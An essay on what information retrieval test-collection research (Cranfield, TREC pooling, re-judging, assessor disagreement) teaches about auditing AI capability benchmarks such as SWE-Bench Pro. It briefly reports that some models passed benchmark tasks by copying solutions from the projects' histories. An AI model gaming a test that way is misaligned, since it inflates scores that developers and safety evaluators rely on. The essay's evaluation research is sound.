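# What information retrieval evaluation teaches about validating AI capability benchmarks

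## How search engines and AI models are tested

Information retrieval (IR) is the study of search systems, which take a request and return documents that should answer it. An AI capability benchmark is a set of tasks, with a method for marking the answers, that developers and outside testers use to find out what an AI model can do. In both IR tests and AI benchmarks, several systems attempt a fixed set of problems and each gets a score. Since the 1960s, IR researchers have also run experiments on the tests themselves, asking for instance whether the same system would have won if someone else had marked the answers, or whether fifty problems are enough to tell two systems apart. People who build benchmarks for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have the same worries but a much shorter record of such experiments to draw on. How much they can borrow from IR depends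 on what they want their scores for, because IR researchers gathered most of their evidence to defend using tests to decide which of two systems is better.

Information retrieval researchers adopted testing early because they had little alternative. A search request usually leaves out most of what the person wants. Someone who types "BBC" into a web search engine expects the broadcaster's home page, and the engine has to infer that from three letters. Sanderson argues in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (2010) that this is why nobody can confidently predict how accurate a search will be before running it.

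### The Cranfield experiments

In the 1950s librarians disagreed about how to index technical papers and had few measurements to settle the argument. One early trial, which a researcher named Gull published in 1956, compared two cataloguing systems using 15,000 catalogue entries and 98 requests. The group behind each system decided for itself which documents were relevant to a request, and the two groups' decisions differed considerably. Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, concluded from this that one central set of relevance decisions should apply to every system under test.

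Cleverdon's first large test, Cranfield I, compared four indexing methods on 18,000 papers using 1,200 questions. Each question had one target paper, and a search succeeded only if it retrieved that paper. A search that missed the target but found five equally useful papers would have counted as a failure.

Cranfield II, in the early 1960s, replaced the single target with a full set of judgements. Cleverdon contacted researchers who had written about 200 recent papers and asked each of them to state, as a question, the problem that their paper had addressed. The references in those papers supplied 1,400 documents, each consisting of a title, author names and an abstract. The researchers rated their own references for relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. Cleverdon's students then checked every document against every question, and went back to the researcher whenever they found another document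 that might be relevant. Published counts of the questions range from 221 to 225, and with 225 the students would have had 315,000 pairs to check.

The elaborate indexing schemes did worse than the simple ones. In *Factors determining the performance of indexing systems. Volume 2, Test results*, Cleverdon and Keen (1966) reported that eight schemes using single terms performed best, six based on an engineering thesaurus came next, and fifteen based on concepts performed worst. Voorhees (2007) recalls in *TREC* that this result was highly controversial at the time. The experiments are now better known for their method than for their findings.

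Researchers still use that method in the form of the test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of topics (written statements of what somebody wants to know), and relevance judgements, which record whether or how far each document answers each topic. A researcher loads the documents into a search system, submits the topics, and collects the list returned for each one. IR researchers call the full set of lists a run.

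The design rests on some heavy simplifications, which Ellen Voorhees, a researcher at the US standards institute, set out in a lecture defending it. The first assumption listed in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* is that a document is relevant if it is about the right topic. Critics dispute this because a document can be on topic and still be no use. The design also assumes that the relevance of one document does not depend on the others, so a tenth copy of the same news story earns as much credit as the first. It treats all relevant documents as equally desirable, and it assumes that the searcher's need does not change while they read and that one set of judgements represents every user. Finally, it assumes that the judgements are complete, meaning that somebody has judged every document for every topic.

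At Cranfield the last assumption was roughly true, thanks to the students. The others are false almost everywhere, as Voorhees acknowledges. She argues that a laboratory test has to be an abstraction. The experimenter keeps the documents and questions fixed so that only the search system varies, which makes comparisons cheaper and more powerful. *The Evolution of Cranfield* (Voorhees, 2019) goes further and credits the method's success largely to its limitations. It argues that ranking documents is similar enough to real searching to be informative, but abstract enough to be cheap and widely applicable. That may well be right, but it needs evidence that the systems that win in the laboratory also serve people better.

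### TREC and the end of complete judgements

By 1990, research groups using the method were working with different data and different measures, so their findings were hard to combine. The test collections were also still very small. According to Sanderson, commercial services were routinely searching hundreds of thousands of documents by the mid-1970s, and their operators doubted that techniques tuned on a few thousand abstracts would work at that scale.

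In 1991 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a large test collection for a text-processing project called Tipster. NIST also proposed a workshop for the wider research community, which became the annual Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), first held in November 1992. NIST sends out documents and topics, and the participating groups submit their runs before the judgements exist. NIST's assessors then judge documents from those runs, and the groups meet to compare scores and debate methods.

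A typical early topic had the title "Impact of foreign textile imports on U.S. textile industry", followed by a one-sentence description and a paragraph explaining what would count as relevant. The imagined user was an information analyst who wanted to find as much as possible, so assessors marked a document relevant if any part of it was relevant, however small. This generous standard suits an analyst better than someone who wants one good web page.

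The standard TREC collections held between 800,000 and a million documents and 50 topics, which makes at least 40 million pairs of document and topic. At thirty seconds a pair, one assessor would need about 333,000 hours, or more than 160 working years, to judge them all for a single year's test. Judging a random sample does not help much, because if 200 of 800,000 documents are relevant to a topic, a sample of 1,000 will contain only 0.25 relevant documents on average. TREC therefore used pooling. Assessors judge only the documents that the participating systems ranked near the top, and the scoring treats everything else as not relevant. This meant giving up the one Cranfield assumption that had been true, that the relevance judgments were complete, and IR researchers had to find out how much that mattered.

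They could do so because NIST kept the runs. Sanderson counts nearly 500 from the main task of the second to eighth conferences. A researcher can rescore these real systems using another assessor's judgements, or only half the topics, and see whether their ranking changes.

### From a ranked list to a score

The two oldest measures are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. Broadening a search tends to raise recall but lower precision, because it retrieves more relevant documents along with more irrelevant ones. Both measures also ignore order, which matters when a system returns a ranked list and most people look only at the top.

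Average precision folds precision, recall and order into one number. At the rank of each relevant document in the list, one works out the precision so far. One then adds up these values and divides by R, the number of relevant documents that exist for the topic:

AP = (sum of the precision at each relevant document's rank) / R

A relevant document that the system missed adds nothing to the sum but still counts in R, so missing it lowers the score. The mean of this score over all topics is mean average precision (MAP), which became one of the field's main measures.

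Average precision needs yes-or-no judgements. In *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, Järvelin and Kekäläinen objected that such judgements give a barely relevant document as much credit as an excellent one. They instead gave each document a gain equal to its relevance grade, and reduced the gain further down the list because a searcher is less likely to read that far. The common version divides the gain by the base-2 logarithm of the rank, starting at rank 2. The logarithm grows slowly, so a document at rank 1,024 still keeps a tenth of its gain. The sum of the discounted gains is the DCG (discounted cumulated gain), and dividing it by the DCG of the best possible ordering gives the normalised version, nDCG.

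Suppose a topic has four relevant documents, two highly relevant (grade 2) and two marginally relevant (grade 1). A system returns five documents with grades 2, 0, 1, 0 and 2, so it misses one of the marginally relevant ones.

| Rank | Grade | Precision at this rank, if relevant | Divisor | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0 | | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
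| 4 | 0 | | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2.32 | 0.86 |

Average precision is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.57. For nDCG, the discounted gains add up to 3.49. The ideal list would have the grades 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and its discounted gains would add up to 2.00 + 2.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 5.13. So nDCG is 3.49 / 5.13 = 0.68.

Sanderson describes a later variant of nDCG that gives more weight to highly relevant documents. It replaces each grade g with 2^g − 1 and divides by log(rank + 1), which gives the same list a score of 0.80. The same list and judgements have now produced scores of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.80, two of which are called nDCG. Any one of these scores would be hard to explain to a searcher on its own, but they become useful when someone runs a second system on the same topics and scores it with the same formula.

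### Comparing two rankings

In much of IR's research on its own tests, researchers rank a set of systems, change something about the test, rank the systems again, and measure how closely the two rankings agree. They usually use Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical and -1 if one is the reverse of the other.

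Suppose four systems rank A, B, C, D under one assessor's judgements and A, C, B, D under another's. Four systems make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, B against C, so tau is (5 - 1) / 6 = 0.67. Swapping two neighbours lowers tau by a third of a point here, but by far less in longer rankings. Tau is easiest to interpret when converted back to the share of pairs that kept their order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.9 means that 95% of the pairs did.

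A high tau can hide a large error about one system. Moving the top system in a ranking of 100 to last place, with the rest kept in the same order, reverses 99 of the 4,950 pairs but leaves tau at 0.96. A researcher who wants to know which search techniques generally work can tolerate this error, but AI evaluation is often about one system, and a company deciding whether to release the misranked system can't.

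### The same parts in an AI benchmark

| Test collection | AI benchmark |
|---|---|
| Topic | One task or question |
| Documents that every system searches | Material supplied with the task, such as a codebase; often none |
| Relevance judgements | Answer key: reference answers, hidden software tests or a marking rubric |
| Assessor | The person or model that marks the answers, if software doesn't |
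| Run | The model's outputs on all the tasks |
| Average precision or nDCG, averaged over topics | Usually the share of tasks passed |

Most rows match well enough, but the match is weakest between the judgements and the answer key. A search system can only return documents from a fixed set, so an assessor's judgement of a document can be reused to score any later system that returns it. An AI model writes something new each time, so its answer key has to be a rule for marking answers nobody has seen before. Such a rule is easy to write for a multiple-choice question and much harder for an essay or a software patch. TREC ran into this problem when it added a question-answering track in 1999. In *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, a talk looking back over her career, Voorhees concedes that the judgements from that track could not evaluate a completely new run.

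It is also somewhat unclear what the "system" is in an AI benchmark, because the score depends on the model's instructions, tools and number of attempts as well as the model itself. The same model may score differently with better tools, just as a search engine would with a different ranking formula.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of claim

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement under equivalent conditions gives the same result. A test is unreliable if a second assessor, or another fifty topics of the same sort, would produce a very different outcome. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. Voorhees gives the example of fluency, which earlier language evaluations used as a stand-in for quality and which no longer works as one, presumably because current models write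 fluently whether or not they are right. Markers might agree almost perfectly on which of two answers reads better without learning which is correct. The IR literature does not always distinguish the two terms. In her lecture on Cranfield, Voorhees calls a test collection reliable if it predicts the relative worth of different approaches, a definition that also covers much of what validity means.

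Whether a test is good enough depends on the claim it is used to support. "A beats B" is a relative claim, while "A can do X" and "A is below a danger threshold" are absolute claims. AI developers use benchmark results for both kinds. When they release a model, they publish its scores beside those of rivals and earlier models. They also use test results to judge whether a model can do useful work unsupervised, or whether it is capable enough at, say, hacking or biology to need extra safeguards.

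The official position in IR is that test collections support only relative comparisons between systems. Voorhees gave this answer to critics who objected that assessors disagree and that nobody can really know recall. She argued that differences between assessors matter only if they change which system scores higher. She considers the absolute score meaningless by itself, because it changes with the assessor and the size of the collection, and even people could not reach the theoretical maximum of 1.0 on both precision and recall. She rules out comparing scores from two different TREC collections, and counts even a subset of a collection as a different collection.

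An experiment at the sixth TREC supports her point about size. Seven groups ran their systems on a 20-gigabyte collection and on a 2-gigabyte subset of it, and the organisers measured precision in the top 20 results. All seven groups scored higher on the full collection, by 39% on average. Hawking and Robertson later traced the rise mainly to the larger collection having more relevant documents per topic, which makes it easier to fill the top 20 with relevant results. Sanderson, who recounts the episode, adds that MAP showed no such increase. The apparent improvement therefore depended on the measure.

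Relative claims hold up better because many errors affect every system alike. Suppose models A and B can solve 70 and 60 of a benchmark's 100 problems, but ten of the problems have faulty keys that reject every correct answer. If the faults remove a tenth of each model's successes, A scores 63 and B scores 54, so A still ranks higher. But if a safety policy requires precautions at a score of 65, the marking error puts A below the threshold. The relative claim also fails if only A can solve the ten faulty problems, because both models then score 60.

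Claims about progress over time need the same care, because each year's TREC used a new collection. To compare systems across years, the group behind SMART, a long-running experimental search system from Cornell University, kept a frozen copy of the system from each of the first eight conferences and ran every copy on every year's collection. On each collection, the later versions scored roughly twice as high as the earliest. Voorhees treats this as evidence of progress across the field, because SMART's results had consistently tracked those of other systems. The comparison shows that newer versions did better than older ones on the same test, but not how good any of them was.

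In her later talk, Voorhees describes test sets as measuring devices with a finite resolution and warns AI evaluators, "Do not interpret measurement error as super-human effectiveness". The opposite mistake, interpreting measurement error as a lack of ability, matters for safety. Showing that a model can do something dangerous requires genuine successes, but showing that it can't also requires reason to think that the model, with suitable tools and enough attempts, would have succeeded if it had been able to. The model's place in a ranking doesn't provide that reason.

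## Pooling: scoring systems when most answers are never judged

Pooling saves assessors a lot of work because they read only the documents that some participating run placed near the top. TREC-8, held in 1999, had about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, which makes roughly 26 million topic-document pairs. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) report in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* that NIST's assessors judged 86,830 of them, about one in 300. Scoring counts every unjudged document as a wrong answer, even though an unknown number of them are relevant.

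### How a pool works

The organisers first decide how many runs they have the resources to judge. For TREC-8, 41 groups submitted 129 runs and NIST pooled 71 of them. For each topic, the organisers take the top k documents from every pooled run, where k is the pool depth (100 for TREC-8). They merge the lists and delete the duplicates. The 71 runs could have produced a pool of 7,100 documents per topic, but they overlapped so much that the largest pool held 2,992 and the smallest 1,046. An assessor reads each document in the pool and marks it relevant or not. The organisers then score all 129 runs, including the 58 they did not pool.

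A tiny example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that documents d1 and d2 are in the pool and an assessor marks both relevant. Document d9 is also relevant, but no pooled run ranked it highly, so nobody judges it. An old system returns d1 and d2. A new system returns d9, d1 and d2, in that order. Their average precision depends on whether anyone has read d9:

| | Old system: d1, d2 | New system: d9, d1, d2 |
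|---|---|---|
| d9 unjudged, so R = 2 | (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1.00 | (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58 |
| d9 judged relevant, so R = 3 | (1/1 + 2/2) / 3 = 0.67 | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 3 = 1.00 |

The new system found all three relevant documents but scored lower than the old system, which found only two. The scoring counted d9 as a mistake that pushed the two known relevant documents down the list. The old system got a perfect score because the scoring set R, the number of relevant documents, at two instead of three.

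Missing judgements do little harm to the ranking if every system misses the same documents, or if the unjudged documents are spread evenly among systems. They do the most harm when a new kind of system finds documents that none of the old ones could, which is also when researchers most need the test to work. IR researchers therefore ask whether a collection is reusable, meaning that it fairly scores systems that had no part in building it.

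### Removing what only one group found

Justin Zobel ran the first well-known check in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998), which Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues summarise in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (2007). Zobel examined the collections from the third, fourth and fifth TRECs and concluded that the pools had missed many relevant documents, especially for topics where many had already been found. Published recall figures were therefore probably too high.

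Zobel then asked whether the gaps were unfair to newcomers, meaning runs that had not contributed to the pool. The "leave out uniques" test simulates a newcomer by taking a run that did contribute, deleting from the answer key the relevant documents that only this run supplied, and scoring the run again. The new score is roughly what the run would have received if it had been submitted after the pool was judged. Since one group's runs tend to retrieve much the same documents, later versions delete all the relevant documents that only that group found.

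The early results were reassuring. Scores changed by an average of 2.2% on the TREC-3 collection and 0.5% on TREC-5, and by 0.8% on TREC-8 with the stricter version. Replacing the assessor can change scores by as much, so researchers treated these differences as noise. The average changes were larger on some collections for searching across languages, at 6.3% and 8.0%, which Buckley and colleagues attribute to low participation.

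Zobel also simulated shallower pools. Quality dropped substantially at a depth of 10 but not at 50, and most later collections used a depth of 50 or more. For some years, a minimum depth of 50 looked like a safe rule.

The test can only simulate new systems that resemble those already in the pool. If all the runs work in much the same way, they find the same documents, so hardly any are unique to one group and the collection passes. Although the test can identify a bad collection, passing it doesn't prove much about systems that nobody has invented yet.

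### Re-judging TREC-8 twenty years later

Search methods changed enough after 1999 to allow a more direct test. Most of the old systems matched words in the query with words in the documents. Neural systems can also match texts that express the same idea in different words. Some researchers suspected these systems were retrieving relevant documents the old pools had missed. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin tested this by having new assessors judge those documents.

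They took five new runs. Two used BM25, a standard formula based on query words. One of these also used RM3, an older technique that adds words from the top results to the query. The other three runs used transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. One reordered BM25's results, another compared numerical representations of the query and the documents, and the third learned how much weight to give each word.

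Judging only the documents that the new runs had found would have biased the answer key towards those runs, so the researchers pooled them with 52 old runs that had not contributed in 1999, to a depth of 50. After they removed the documents that the original assessors had judged, 3,842 remained. The new assessors studied the old judgements to see how their predecessors had understood each topic, and did not know which system had retrieved which document.

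The researchers found 158 relevant documents among the 3,842, and none for 18 of the 50 topics. They then ranked all 134 runs with the old judgements and again with the enlarged set. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.9933 for mean average precision and 0.9991 for precision in the top ten. The 134 runs form 8,911 pairs, so a tau of 0.9933 means only about 30 pairs changed order. No run gained more than 23 relevant documents, fewer than one for every two topics.

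Rankings on single topics were less stable. On topic 432, the assessors added four relevant documents to the original 28, and one neural run climbed 53 places. Its average precision rose only from 0.0022 to 0.0188, but nearly all the automatic systems had scored so low on this topic that this small gain moved it past dozens of them.

The neural runs in this experiment were also not very good. The best came 52nd out of 134 with the original judgements, just behind BM25 with RM3, and the other two did worse than plain BM25. The researchers had trained them on a different collection and applied them without adjustment. A stronger system might have found more. Voorhees and colleagues concede that only judging the whole collection could rule this out, but they think it unlikely. To receive a seriously unfair score, a system would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above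 most of the known ones, on many topics.

This seems right for TREC-8, whose pools were unusually good. They were deep, and they drew on manual runs, in which a person intervened, for example by rewriting queries or checking results. To test how much the manual runs mattered, the researchers removed the 1,131 relevant documents that only those runs had contributed. They then added pools from the neural runs and the unpooled automatic runs, which recovered fewer than 100 of the missing documents. The key had lost about a fifth of its 4,728 relevant documents, yet tau for mean average precision was still 0.9818. The reduced key would have badly underestimated the number of relevant documents, but it ranked these systems almost exactly as the full key did.

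### Where pooling failed

Buckley and colleagues discovered a pooling failure because of one unusual run. In 2005, TREC reused 50 difficult topics from earlier years on AQUAINT, a new collection of just over a million news stories. NIST pooled 50 runs to a depth of 55. The pool looked sound by the standards of the time because the runs were varied and many involved human help.

Buckley's company, Sabir Research, submitted a run that used the old judgements. For each topic, the system took the 250 terms that occurred most often in the relevant documents of the earlier collection and adjusted their weights to find similar documents in the new one. The run's overall score was only slightly above the median. But of the 2,750 documents it contributed to the pools, about 405 were relevant and had been supplied by no other run, the highest proportion for any run in TREC's main collections. Without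 those documents in the answer key, the run's mean average precision would have fallen by almost a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202.

This happened because search systems sensibly give a high rank to documents that contain the words of the topic's title. In a larger collection, more documents contain those words, and they fill all 55 places that each run has in the pool. For example, suppose a topic had the title "foreign textile imports". An article about cheap overseas shirts putting a mill out of business might be relevant but contain few of the title words. It would rank too low to enter the pool, so no assessor would read it.

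Buckley and colleagues measured the effect by calculating how often words from the topic titles appeared in the relevant documents. The average was 0.719 for AQUAINT and 0.588 for the older collection on the same 50 topics, and AQUAINT had the higher value on 48 of them. Among the relevant documents that only the Sabir run had found, the average was 0.530. The old rule about a depth of 50 had worked because the collections were small, and the depth a pool needs depends on the size of the collection.

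TREC's terabyte collections, with 25 million web pages, were probably more biased. Even at rank 1,000, an average title word still appeared in about 68% of the retrieved documents, so no pool of practical size could have gone deep enough to get past documents containing title words. The 2005 terabyte collection still did tolerably well on the leave-out-uniques test, with an average change of 3.9%, because the runs all emphasised title words and removing one group's contribution made little difference. Buckley and colleagues had only circumstantial evidence of bias here, because nobody had submitted a run like Sabir's that could reveal it.

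They did offer some comfort to researchers who had already published results. Comparisons between systems in the pool should still be fair, and a new system that beats them despite the bias is a real improvement. The bias can, however, make a good new method look no better than existing ones, and its inventors may then abandon it. An error that hides ability makes a researcher's claim of progress more cautious, but it can lead an AI company to claim wrongly that its model is too weak to be dangerous.

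#### The 2021 Deep Learning collection

TREC faced a harder version of the problem in its Deep Learning track, a series of tests that supplied large amounts of training data for neural systems. Assessors first pooled and judged the top ten documents from each run. A program then used their decisions to predict which remaining documents were most likely to be relevant. The assessors judged some of those, the program updated its predictions, and the process continued until it found few new relevant documents or the money ran out. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) reported in *TREC Deep Learning Track* that the earlier collections were complete enough to score a new system without further judging.

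In 2021 the organisers enlarged the document collection from 3.2 million to 11.9 million and the passage collection from 8.8 million to 138 million, and the same procedure failed. Voorhees reports that assessors in the document task made 13,058 judgements on 57 topics. For 40 of those topics, more than half of the judged documents were relevant, compared with a usual share of about 6% in older TREC collections. When most of the documents an assessor reads are relevant, the collection probably contains many more relevant documents that the assessor hasn't read.

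This spoiled two families of measures. Average precision needs R, the total number of relevant documents, and nobody had a reasonable estimate of it. Measures based only on the top of the list don't need R, but they had become so easy that many systems got nearly full marks and could not be separated. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports one run that had a relevant document in first place for all 57 topics, and more than a dozen others that came close.

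NIST paid for another 9,255 judgements to investigate. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) concluded in *Too many Relevants* that the collection "is not reusable", and that recall-based measures were unreliable even for the runs that had helped to build it. The usual quality checks also failed because they compare systems' scores, which were unreliable. On the download page for the judgements, *2021 Deep Learning Track* (2022), NIST warns that comparing scores from the original and enlarged sets is "methodologically invalid".

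A collection can be stable even when a high share of its judged documents are relevant. In 2020 TREC built a collection of research papers about COVID-19, and for some topics almost three quarters of the judged documents were relevant. Voorhees reports in *Building Reusable Test Collections* that it still passed the stability tests. The collection was much smaller, and assessors had judged about 1% of it for some topics, a very large share by TREC's standards.

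The organisers of the 2022 Deep Learning track chose harder topics, concentrated the judging and removed duplicate passages. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) describes the resulting test collection as reusable again. The fix is reasonable, but Buckley and colleagues had pointed out its drawback fifteen years earlier. If organisers choose topics for having few relevant documents, the results apply to searches of that kind and may be a poor guide to others.

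### Getting more out of fewer judgements

Other remedies keep the topics but change the scoring or the choice of documents to judge. The simplest is to stop counting unjudged documents as wrong answers. A measure called bpref ignores them and, for each known relevant document, deducts credit for known non-relevant documents that the system ranked above it. In the example with d9, both systems would score 1.0, so the new system no longer loses but gets no credit for being better. Bpref also cannot correct a biased set of judgements. On the terabyte collections, it ranked the systems almost exactly as mean average precision did, which at first led people to think the pools were fine.

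Organisers can go further and estimate the missing judgements. They divide the retrieved documents into bands by rank and judge a random sample from each, usually sampling more heavily near the top. Suppose that assessors judge 50 of the 500 documents in one band and find five relevant. Each judged document stands for ten, so the band is estimated to contain 50 relevant documents. According to Buckley and colleagues, such sampling can estimate mean average precision accurately from 10% to 20% of the usual judgements, but they were unsure how it would interact with bias. Soboroff (2007) describes a trial of random sampling in TREC's 2006 terabyte track, in which the sample ranked systems somewhat differently from the pool. Voorhees adds that the quality of the estimates depends heavily on how the sample is drawn, and that the resulting collections support fewer measures.

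Organisers can also choose each document to judge based on what the assessors have found so far. In move-to-front pooling, all runs start with equal priority, and the assessor judges the highest-ranked unjudged document from the run with the highest priority. If the document is relevant, that run goes to the front of the queue, and if not, its priority falls. Buckley and colleagues calculated that with the budget of a depth-50 pool, this method would find 79% of the relevant documents in the official pool while judging only 48% of the non-relevant ones. They estimated that it would let a depth-100 budget reach to about rank 200, which is useful but far from enough for 25 million web pages.

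In 2017, TREC tried a method related to this one. It favoured documents from the runs that were yielding relevant documents at the highest rates, while still judging some from the other runs. In simulations, this approach had produced collections as good as pooling's with far fewer judgements, but the real collection was less reusable than its builders had hoped.

Voorhees's follow-up experiments suggest why. For one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its top 100. The slot-machine method kept returning to that run, which supplied a third of the relevant documents in the key. That would favour any system that worked in a similar way. Voorhees built keys with this method and by random sampling, using an average of 300 judgements per topic, and compared the resulting system rankings with the ranking from the full collection. On precision in the top ten, one run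 dropped 11 places under the slot-machine method, while no run dropped more than one place under sampling. On mean average precision, the largest drop was two places under the slot-machine method and seven under sampling.

Voorhees therefore argues for finding an unbiased set of relevant documents, even if it is smaller, rather than as many as possible. But she admits that nobody knows how to guarantee an unbiased set, or how to prove that an existing one is unbiased.

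### Correct answers that an AI benchmark rejects

AI benchmarks also have cases like document d9, where a correct solution is marked wrong because nobody foresaw it when writing the answer key. In coding benchmarks, for example, the model receives a software project and a description of something to fix or add, and hidden tests check whether its code works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A model can fix the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

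If the key rejects a correct solution from one model, the other models' scores stay the same, because a pass rate always divides by the number of tasks. This is an advantage over IR, where a pool that misses d9 lowers the new system's score and also raises the old one's, because R is too small.

After finding faults in SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, says SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 professional software projects, and that human experts clarified vague tasks to make sure they were solvable. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation.

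#### How OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro

An automated filter first examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two separate ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task. They could read the project's code, run the tests and look at how models had failed. Access to the code mattered because a vague instruction is often clear enough to somebody who has read the surrounding code. OpenAI repeated each investigation several times, and then a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. The review classified 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

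In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They judged it from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis, and referred disagreements for further investigation. The engineers classified 249 tasks, or 34.1%, as broken. Their judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

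The defects fell mainly into four categories:

| Defect | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require details of implementation that the task does not mention | Working code fails | Too low |
| The task leaves out requirements that the hidden tests enforce | Reasonable code fails | Too low |
| The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete code passes | Too high |
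| The task description is misleading or contradicts the tests | Code that follows the description fails | Too low |

The Decoder's report *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a contradictory task from the OpenLibrary project. The instructions specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

OpenAI blames how the benchmark's builders collected the tasks. They took the tasks from the history of real projects, where programmers had often discussed a change at length before writing it. Programmers wrote the tests in these projects to check that particular change and never meant them to accept every other way of doing the job.

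An incomplete pool can only miss relevant documents, but SWE-Bench Pro also has tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Errors in SWE-Bench Pro can therefore raise or lower a score, and there is no simple way to correct a published one. The best models' pass rate had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks. By the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Assuming that broken tasks are impossible and dividing 80.3% by the agents' share of sound tasks would give a corrected score of 111%.

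Some of those passes presumably came from tests that were too easy, and others from models guessing what an over-strict test required. Leaked answers may have helped too. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. After the firm switched to another benchmark, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 overtook Anthropic's with Opus 4.8 in its index. That change doesn't show how much the broken tasks mattered, since the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

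The 30% figure is uncertain. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag never received the deeper review, so OpenAI's estimate omits any defects the filter missed, and the true number could be higher. Sampling methods from IR could help estimate how many it missed. If engineers reviewed a random 50 of the unflagged tasks and found five broken, they would expect about 45 broken tasks among the 445.

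### Why re-checking only the failures misleads

When people suspect that an answer key is faulty, they naturally start by checking the tasks that the best models fail, which is a sensible way to find errors. OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, covered only the 138 of 500 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. The results of such an audit become a problem if someone uses them to calculate a corrected score.

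Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks. Eight of the passes are wrong solutions that weak tests let through, and 12 of the 30 failures are correct solutions that strict tests rejected. The model really solved 70 - 8 + 12 = 74 tasks. An auditor who checks only the failures will find the 12 but none of the eight, and raise the score to 82. This moves the score from four points too low to eight points too high.

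Deleting the 12 faulty tasks still leaves the model's score too high. The model now passes 70 of 88 tasks, or 80%, but only 62 of those passes are genuine, so its true pass rate is 70%. Each round of such repairs removes only errors that lower the model's score, so the errors that raise it remain.

Selective checking can also make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose models A and B can each solve 70 tasks, but the key wrongly rejects ten correct solutions from each, on different tasks, so both score 60. An auditor then checks only the tasks that A failed and corrects the key, which raises A's score to 70. If A passed all ten tasks on which the key wrongly rejected B's solutions, the auditor never checks those tasks, and B's score stays at 60.

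Voorhees and colleagues faced this danger when they re-judged TREC-8, so they mixed the new runs with 52 old ones and didn't tell the assessors which system had found each document. Benchmark auditors could take similar precautions by collecting solutions from several quite different models and from human programmers, then having engineers judge a random sample of both passes and failures without knowing who wrote them. They could also adapt the leave-out-uniques test. If they had relaxed a test only because model A's solution showed that it was too strict, they would restore the old version and see how far A's score fell. A large fall would suggest that the next unusual model will also receive an unfair score. After any repair, they would need to rescore every model with the new key, for the reason NIST gives about its two sets of judgements.

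### Answers that a program can check exactly

Some AI benchmarks have no equivalent of an unjudged document, because a program can check any answer, including one the author didn't foresee. If a task asks for the prime factors of a large number, a program can check that the proposed factors are prime and that their product is the original number. It doesn't matter how the model found them or whether the task's author knew the answer. Similarly, a proof checker accepts any valid proof written in its formal language, even one that no mathematician has thought of. The author can still set the wrong problem, for instance by stating a theorem in an easier form than intended, but the checker will not reject a correct solution to the problem as stated.

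Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and they may require details that don't matter. They can still look equally exact because they run automatically and, if well built, give the same verdict every time. The hidden test in the OpenLibrary task, for example, consistently required two spaces.

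## When the people who mark the answers disagree or are wrong

Human assessors are less consistent than software tests. Two people often disagree about whether a document is relevant to a topic, and the same person may judge it differently a few months later. Voorhees calls this inconsistency the most frequently cited problem with test collections. It looks serious because a system's score depends on the judgements, and NIST could easily have assigned the topic to someone else.

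Researchers have tested how much disagreement between assessors matters by asking new people to judge the same documents and then rescoring the same systems. The assessors disagreed a great deal, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. This supports claims about how systems compare, but not claims about their absolute scores. Auditors have recently found AI benchmarks whose answer keys contain enough mistakes to make absolute scores badly wrong.

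### Judging the same documents again

IR researchers usually measure agreement between two assessors by overlap, which is the number of documents both marked relevant divided by the number that at least one marked relevant. If each assessor marks ten documents relevant and six of these are the same, they have marked 14 different documents between them, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

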